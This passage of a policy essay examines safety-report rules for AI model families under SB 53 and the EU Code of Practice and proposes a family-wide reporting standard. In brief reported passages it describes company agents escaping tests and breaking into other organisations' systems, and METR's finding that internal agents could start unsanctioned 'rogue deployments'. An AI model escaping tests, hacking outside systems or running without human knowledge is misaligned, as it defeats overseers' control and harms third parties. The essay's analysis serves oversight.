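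It is harder to tell whether a smaller model in the same family counts as a new model. It does if the developer pre-trains it separately. A student distilled from the flagship could count as a new model or as part of the flagship. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and its compute rules allow for a teacher and student that are the same model. As under SB 53, the answer probably depends on whether the student starts from the flagship's weights or from its own.

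A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a flagship trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, that is 4 × 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an upper-tier model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission expects companies to cross this threshold only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

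Compute is a poor guide to this kind of risk, because someone can train the refusals out of a downloaded model with a tiny fraction of those amounts. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still call that a significant change, but the company would have no numerical threshold for predicting that decision.

### The Model Report and its deadlines

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to sending the AI Office a Model Report on each upper-tier model.

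| Event | What the developer owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| First release in the EU | Model Report | By release |
| First release, if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith | Interim report, then the full one | Interim report without delay; full report up to 15 business days late |
| A deliberate change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | New full assessment and updated report | Both finished before the change reaches the market |
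| Another event that undermines the case, such as a serious incident | Updated report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| The developer's most capable models stay on sale | Updated report | At least every six months |

The developer must give an update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, although the good-faith delay can also apply to updates.

Offering a model for free counts as releasing it, so a developer can't postpone the report by calling a widely available model "experimental". Fifteen business days is three weeks, about as long as the public waited for the first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at launch, the interim report must already include the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, with its safety margins. The developer can postpone only the rest of the evidence.

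The full report must contain more than most public cards do. The developer must state what conditions would make its safety case fail. It must include all relevant test results, explain how it ran the tests, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also describe every version on sale and how their risks and safeguards differ. Every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and look for other systemic risks.

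A developer that follows the Code normally has to involve outside evaluators before release. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Google left AISI's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro until after the launch, which the Code would not normally allow.

Changes that can require an update include further training, new tools and more computing power while the model answers. Google's February 2026 Deep Think release was a change of the last kind if it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google first said. Google would then have had to decide whether the extra reasoning materially weakened its case for release. If so, Google had to complete a new assessment before the launch, and the AI Office, unlike the Midas Project, was entitled to see it.

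A developer can skip the six-month renewal if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The renewal requirement often doesn't apply to small models because they aren't among the developer's most capable.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code includes a formal version of the argument developers make when they use tests of one model as evidence that another is safe. It applies to each risk separately, so a small model can qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk.

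The reference model must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Models on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 don't need the assessment or the Model Report. OpenAI could therefore propose GPT-4.1, which it launched without a safety report, as a reference model. This exception matters less as small models surpass the flagships of early 2025.

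For the new model, the developer has to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant, up-to-date light benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk
- it knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher

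It must also leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty. These conditions are stricter than those in Google's Flash cards, which allow any gain that Google considers immaterial in a risk domain. Gemini 3.6 Flash far outscored its reference model on long software projects, so it would not meet the EU conditions for cyberattack risk if that benchmark counts as relevant.

The condition about safeguards covers only *known* differences, and a developer that never tests a small model's refusals won't know of any. But the published experiments on distillation make it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a loss of refusals.

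A small model that qualifies still needs a Model Report, in which the developer justifies both the reference model and the comparison. The developer gets four concessions:

- it doesn't need outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release
- it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access for that risk afterwards
- it can skip the six-month renewals, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified
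- it doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report

A model that used these concessions probably can't serve as a reference for another, since Samwald and colleagues treat the skipped work as missing from the full assessment. On that reading, a developer can't build a chain in which each model serves as the reference for the next.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. Google released four Flash models in less than six months in 2026, so a small model could be obsolete before its developer had to test it fully.

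### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and must keep it confidential. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The Code sets no separate deadline for publishing the summary.

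The developer first judges whether publication is necessary. This discretion matters less for a flagship, because SB 53 usually requires a public report by release anyway. For a smaller model, there may be no public safety report under either set of rules.

### One flagship and its small sibling

Suppose a signatory releases the invented flagship from the California example on Monday 11 January 2027 and its separately trained sibling on 12 April. The flagship was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the sibling with 1.2 × 10²⁵.

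The flagship's Model Report is due on 11 January. If the AI Office accepts a delay, the developer sends an interim report that day and the full one by 1 February. If it sends the full report on time and no exception applies, the first renewal is due by 11 July.

The sibling is far below California's threshold but just above the EU's. An honest estimate may still fall below the EU threshold, because the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. A developer could report 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and stay within that margin. If the developer had distilled the sibling from the flagship on the same text, the operations used to run the flagship would bring the total to 5.2 × 10²⁵, well over the EU threshold.

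If the sibling is over the threshold, the developer can ask the Commission to move it to the lower tier. If the Commission refuses, the developer can use the flagship as the reference model. Here are invented benchmark scores, where higher means more capable:

| Risk | Flagship | Sibling | Can the sibling qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 61 | 44 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 49 | Yes |
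| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 33 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 35 | 43 | No |

The sibling model does better on the last benchmark because the developer trained it for long unsupervised tasks. Assuming the model meets the other conditions for the first three risks, the developer needs outside evaluators only for loss of control. The developer must still give the AI Office a Model Report by 12 April.

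The Code doesn't specify whether a model that qualifies for only some risks needs a public summary. The natural reading is that the sibling needs one, at least for loss of control and if publication is necessary. If the sibling had qualified for all four risks, the developer could have sold it in both California and the EU without publishing any safety results for it, only the summary of its training content.

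### Who signed the Code

More than two dozen organisations signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it promised Model Reports like the others but has to show in its own way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

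A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta has not promised to deliver a Model Report by release, but it has to assess the risks of any upper-tier model and keep its test results ready for the AI Office.

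### Powers, fines and older models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order safeguards or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code.

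The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the officials tested. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

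Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the dates for general-purpose models.

The Commission applies this transition period to a model's whole life and counts a developer's later versions as the same model. This broad definition brings more versions under the rules elsewhere, but here it gives some of them extra time. A developer that first sold a model in early 2025 could therefore argue that an update from late 2026 also has until August 2027 to comply.

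### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

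Both companies' agents reportedly escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's sources said this could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The reported case does not involve late or missing Model Reports.

The Code's documentation requirements could still apply. Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also lists serious incidents as a possible reason to update a Model Report. In June, OpenAI had begun a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission could ask whether OpenAI's safety case for that model still held in July.

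Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act may not cover them because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and both companies were running tests. But the Act's recitals call for developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of pre-training. The exclusion is also harder to apply to a model that customers are already using.

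The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the European Commission could fine developers. In its guidelines, the Commission wrote that it would fine developers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026, so it may also have to show that OpenAI's failings lasted until then.

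## What a standard for a whole model family would contain

Under the California and EU rules, a developer can sell a small model without publishing any safety results for it. Companies, evaluators and auditors have between them proposed most of the parts of a standard that would close this gap, but nobody has combined them, and several of the proposals deal mainly with flagship models.

### A public register

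The easiest part to provide is a list of every model and version a developer offers. Each entry would give the exact version, the day outsiders first got access, the parent model and how the developer made the new one from it, whether the weights are public, and a link to the safety report or a note that none exists. Anyone could then check in a minute whether a model has a report. Without such a list, SemiAnalysis had to search for reports on 857 models, and commentators were still writing in July that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no model card, two months after Google published one.

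Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix that lists all Claude models by release date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute AVERI, proposes a public tracker run by an oversight body. The tracker would show each company's safety policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. It is organised by company, so it would need another level for individual models.

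A developer can easily keep its own list up to date, but it can also leave out a model or quietly change a date. It can't do this to a list kept by an outside body, but that body may not know that a new version exists. As a compromise, the developer could file each entry at release, and the outside body could store it with a timestamp.

Companies will probably dislike naming the parent model, because "distilled from Gemini 3 Pro" reveals more than Google's "built off of". But the entry needs only the parent and the general method, and without them a reader can't judge which test results carry over from the parent. Such an entry would also have shown which model Google's Deep Think was running on in February 2026.

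### What triggers a report

Anthropic has proposed two different triggers for requiring a system card. In December 2025, it wanted the law to require one when a developer deploys a model, and an update if the developer substantially modifies it. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, the company's June 2026 proposal to governments, would require a card only if the new model is materially more capable in one of four areas of severe risk than anything the developer has already deployed, or if it has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability (Anthropic, 2026).

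Most small models would need no card under the June version, since they are weaker than a flagship already on sale. The clause on safeguards is useful because it could cover a compressed copy that refuses fewer harmful requests. But a developer has to test the copy to find out whether it does, and the proposal doesn't require that. Anthropic's own practice is stricter than its proposal, since it publishes a system card each time it releases a model.

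*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls thresholds imperfect but necessary and advises policymakers to decide what outcome they want before choosing one. A family-wide standard has two purposes, so it needs two thresholds. Customers need to know how the version they use behaves, so the first threshold can be met whenever the weights change or the public can first download them. The second, for expensive tests related to weapons or cyberattacks, can depend on the model's capability and purpose.

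It is harder to set a rule for changes to tools, reasoning time or filters, because if each one required a report, developers would be writing about trivial adjustments every day. They could instead rerun their automated tests after such a change and report only if a score moved by more than an amount fixed in advance. Calling a model "preview", "mini" or "not a frontier model" would not affect whether a report was required in any of these cases.

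### The deadline

The developer should publish the report by the time anyone outside the company gets the model for any purpose other than testing it. SB 53 already sets roughly this deadline for the models it covers. Anthropic's June proposal ties the deadline to "general access", which would let a developer run a long preview without publishing a report.

A standard could also count the reporting deadline from a model's internal use, before its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A full public report on every internal model would give competitors a lot of information, and many of those models never reach customers.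 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a narrower rule. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

Safety reports for models with downloadable weights should be due earlier, because nobody can recall the weights. A deadline two weeks before release would give outsiders some time to read the report and object.

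### A core report and a full one

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on capability assessments describes three increasingly demanding kinds of test. A developer can first compare the new model with an older one. If the comparison is inconclusive, it can test for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. Finally, it can simulate much of an attack, with and without the model's help. For models behind the frontier, the Forum expects the comparison to be enough in most cases.

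This suggests a natural division. The full report, for a flagship or a model specialised in a risky field, would cover whichever of these tests the developer needed. The core report, for everything else, would contain the comparison and the results that a developer can't borrow from another model:

- how often this version refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and tells the truth under pressure
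- how it behaves when it works unsupervised, if customers can use it that way
- its scores on quick danger tests, next to those of the reference model
- its safeguards, and any that the reference model has but it lacks
- which tests the developer skipped, and why

The scores should be actual rates, with the number of test cases, not just changes from an earlier model. All this would fit in a few pages, not much more than the one or two Mitchell and colleagues first suggested for a model card.

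A core report also has to make sense by itself. It can link to the full report for methods, but readers shouldn't have to open a third document. To find a description of Gemini 3.8 Flash's training data, they have to open six. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a decent example of a self-contained report. Anthropic attributes a risk rating there to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents and links the discussion in a longer report, which readers don't need to open to understand the reason for the rating.

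### Conditions and an expiry date for borrowed results

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can justify releasing a new model by comparing it with an earlier one in two cases. The new model may be broadly less capable than one that was safe enough without safeguards, or about as capable as one that safeguards made safe, provided the developer will use similar safeguards again. A developer that releases the weights can't rely on the second case, because users can remove the safeguards.

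The Forum also sets out what makes a comparison accurate. Testers should prompt both models in the same way, check that the questions weren't in the training data, and distinguish a model that can't answer from one that refuses. The test must also still be hard enough to tell the models apart. If two models both score 98% on a biology quiz, one may still be much more dangerous than the other.

A standard could add this to the main conditions of the EU's Code of Practice, which are a fully tested reference model and a comparison, with a margin for error, in each area of risk. The developer should also publish that margin and name the safeguards it relies on.

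The result should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and to lose its status automatically when one of these changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. Anthropic has tried writing such limits in advance by extending its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope, as described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

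A fixed date is a useful fallback when people can't agree whether a change was material. Six months is a reasonable choice, since in Epoch AI's data small models caught up with earlier flagships in roughly five to eleven months. A shorter period could lead to rushed, lower-quality work, which Anthropic wanted to avoid when it extended its required testing interval from three months to six.

### Corrections and missing reports

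Each document needs a dated log of changes, and the old versions should stay online. For example, on 25 June 2026 Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Anyone who had quoted the summary before then had the wrong rating, and the log lets them find out. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, had its first logged corrections three days after publication.

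If a report or test is missing on the day it is due, the developer should publish a notice that day with the reason and a date for the missing part. The closest precedent is from October 2024, when Anthropic candidly admitted, though only afterwards, that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It explained that it had used the extra time to get better results from the models, and it listed other shortfalls, such as tests that had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

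If delay notices have no consequences, developers could routinely use them to publish late. The register could show how often each developer has filed one and whether it met the new date. Anthropic's June proposal includes a much stronger option, which would let a government agency stop a developer from deploying more covered models until it had published what was required. That seems proportionate when a flagship's full report is overdue, but excessive when a core report is a week late.

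Redactions need similar treatment. Under its current policy, Anthropic discloses each redaction in its public risk reports and tries to give a brief reason.

### Reports on each release and reports on the whole company

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which cover its models together. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced these reports and requires one every three to six months. Each report must include every model on public sale on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

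The first report has a section for each of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and covered other models more briefly. For known chemical and biological weapons, it also assessed Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model it sold under its lighter safeguards. This is an efficient way to cover a family, because if the most capable model under each set of safeguards is acceptable, the less capable ones under the same safeguards probably are too, as long as the safeguards work equally well on them.

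Periodic reports can reveal problems unrelated to a launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months in exchanges with its contractors. A system card might never have mentioned this, because the fault lay in how the company ran its filters, not in a new model.

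METR makes a related case for assessing companies. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" that ran without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release.

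Periodic reports are a poor substitute for release reports, however. If Anthropic releases a small model the day after a coverage date, the report on that period can appear 30 days later without mentioning the model. The next report is due up to six months after that, so the model could be on sale for about seven months before a report covers it. Anthropic's policy requires an earlier analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, which a small model usually isn't. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the one-month gap in the August report was now rather long.

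That report is also 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Someone choosing a cheap model for customer service needs a refusal rate and shouldn't have to search a report that long to find it. A model family needs both kinds of report, and Anthropic publishes both.

### An outside check

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds the Risk Reports valuable but still largely reliant on the company's own account. An outside reader with access to confidential material can make a real difference. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR published the review on 8 May, along with a second version that took account of changes Anthropic was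 expected to make. By then the February report was more than two months old, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the conclusion didn't cover. Anthropic's current policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) takes the industry's view that outside assessments can complement a developer's own safety work but not replace it. Brundage and colleagues want more from outside assessments, and define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They say the leading companies should soon reach the second, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. The top two levels, at which an auditor could detect serious deception, aren't feasible yet.

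No auditor could repeat every test on every version. Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling logs to catch selective disclosure, and the same approach would work for core reports, because the developer couldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. If two of a developer's ten core reports contain serious errors and the auditor rechecks three at random, the auditor has a 53% chance of finding at least one of the two.

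Independence is harder to achieve. In METR's pilot, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks companies had recently published sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

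AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones. For now, Anthropic's own policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models able to automate AI research and has significant redactions, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

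### Five releases in six months

Suppose a developer releases a model family called Heron in 2027. The developer finished testing the flagship for dangerous capabilities on 22 January, with safeguards off, and found that it was below every capability threshold. These results expire on 22 July.

| Release | Date | Document due | Danger tests it can reuse | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, the flagship, labelled "preview" | 1 February | Full report on 1 February | None | All |
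| Heron Mini, distilled from Heron | 15 March | Core report on 15 March | Heron's full tests | Behaviour; quick danger tests |
| 4-bit copy of Mini, free to download | 19 April | Core report on 5 April | Heron's full tests | Behaviour; quick danger tests |
| Heron 1.1, which fixes a security flaw | 7 June | Notice on 7 June; core report by 14 June | Heron's full tests | Behaviour; quick danger tests |
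| Heron Cyber, tuned to find software flaws | 26 July | Full report on 26 July | None, as Heron's have expired | All |

The developer compares Mini's 4-bit copy with both Mini and Heron because it never fully tested Mini. It can reuse Heron's results for a downloadable model only because Heron without safeguards was below the thresholds.

If the developer published its last periodic report on 1 February, the next is due by 1 August. With a coverage date of 2 July, that report could omit Heron Cyber, the riskiest of the five, although a rule like Anthropic's on significantly more capable models might require a separate analysis. Under the family standard, customers get a full report on the same day as the model.

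### Cost, delay and other objections

Developers will object first to the staff time needed to test each variant. In the Heron example, suppose the behaviour tests take 4 days, the quick danger tests 3, and the full danger tests 60 (20 for each of three areas of risk). Testing all five models in full would take 5 × 64 = 320 days. Under the standard, the two full reports would take 64 days each and the three core reports 7 each, for a total of 149. These numbers are invented, but full tests take far longer than quick ones, so the standard should save a lot of time in practice.

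The expiry date might lead a company to rush a launch. If the developer had released Heron Cyber by 22 July, it could have reused Heron's non-cyber results and tested for 26 days instead of 64. Letting developers renew old results by repeating the tests most likely to be out of date would reduce this risk.

A strict deadline could also delay an update that makes a model safer, so Heron 1.1 gets a notice and an extra week for the report. The developer should still run the automated behaviour tests before release, since a fix for one problem can cause another, but it can write up the results later. Anyone reading the register will be able to see if a developer declares every update urgent.

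A full report on biology tests could help attackers, so developers should be able to remove methods and working attacks. The core report is less sensitive. An attacker could learn from it which version is easiest to trick, but could also find that out by trying a few hundred prompts, which most customers will never do.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will turn into a "checkbox exercise", and the same could happen to core reports. A fixed list of tests encourages developers to train for them. Auditors can counter this by choosing some tests themselves and keeping them private. Some box-ticking is tolerable, though, because a dull table showing how often hidden instructions succeed is more useful to a customer than a well-written card that omits this.

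Proposals usually exempt small developers by setting a size threshold. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic's first transparency proposal suggested a cutoff such as $100 million in annual revenue. The June 2026 version covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Such thresholds make sense for full reports and audits. But size is a bad reason to exempt a company from the register and the automated tests, because these cost little and a small company's model may have millions of downloads. Hobbyists who compress someone else's model could just register the copy and mark it as untested.

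### Who should write the rules

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks the companies should not write the standard themselves. In its article on broken safety commitments, Gallagher compares AI with financial accounting. American companies don't write the accounting rules they are audited against. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes them under the oversight of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gallagher argues that auditing achieves little if the rules are hollow, and gives Anthropic's compliance framework as an example of a document designed to be easy to pass. The article also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for reaching them.

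Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53 for not being prescriptive. In Gallagher's summary, he argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Anthropic has similarly argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's own policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

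The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gallagher grants that Ball is probably right about policymakers and technical standards, but objects to letting companies set the standards they have to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Ball as an author, although that doesn't mean he endorses all of it. He also advised on the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, in which Ziosi and colleagues defend combining flexible rules with independent verification. The guide lists him as now working at OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome.

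The accounting comparison has limits. Accountants measure money, using methods that don't become useless every few months. Independent rules also didn't prevent the accounting scandal at Enron, after which Congress created another body to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent body for AI.

Only part of a family-wide standard needs to be revised quickly. Tests for biological weapons will keep changing, so an expert body that can update them quickly should choose them. Rules requiring a register, a deadline, a change log and a notice of missing results don't depend on any test method, so lawmakers could write them now with little risk that they would go out of date.

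AI does not yet have a body like the accounting board to handle the technical part. AEF-1 is a start, but it sets terms for evaluators, so someone independent of the developers would still have to decide which tests belong in a core report.
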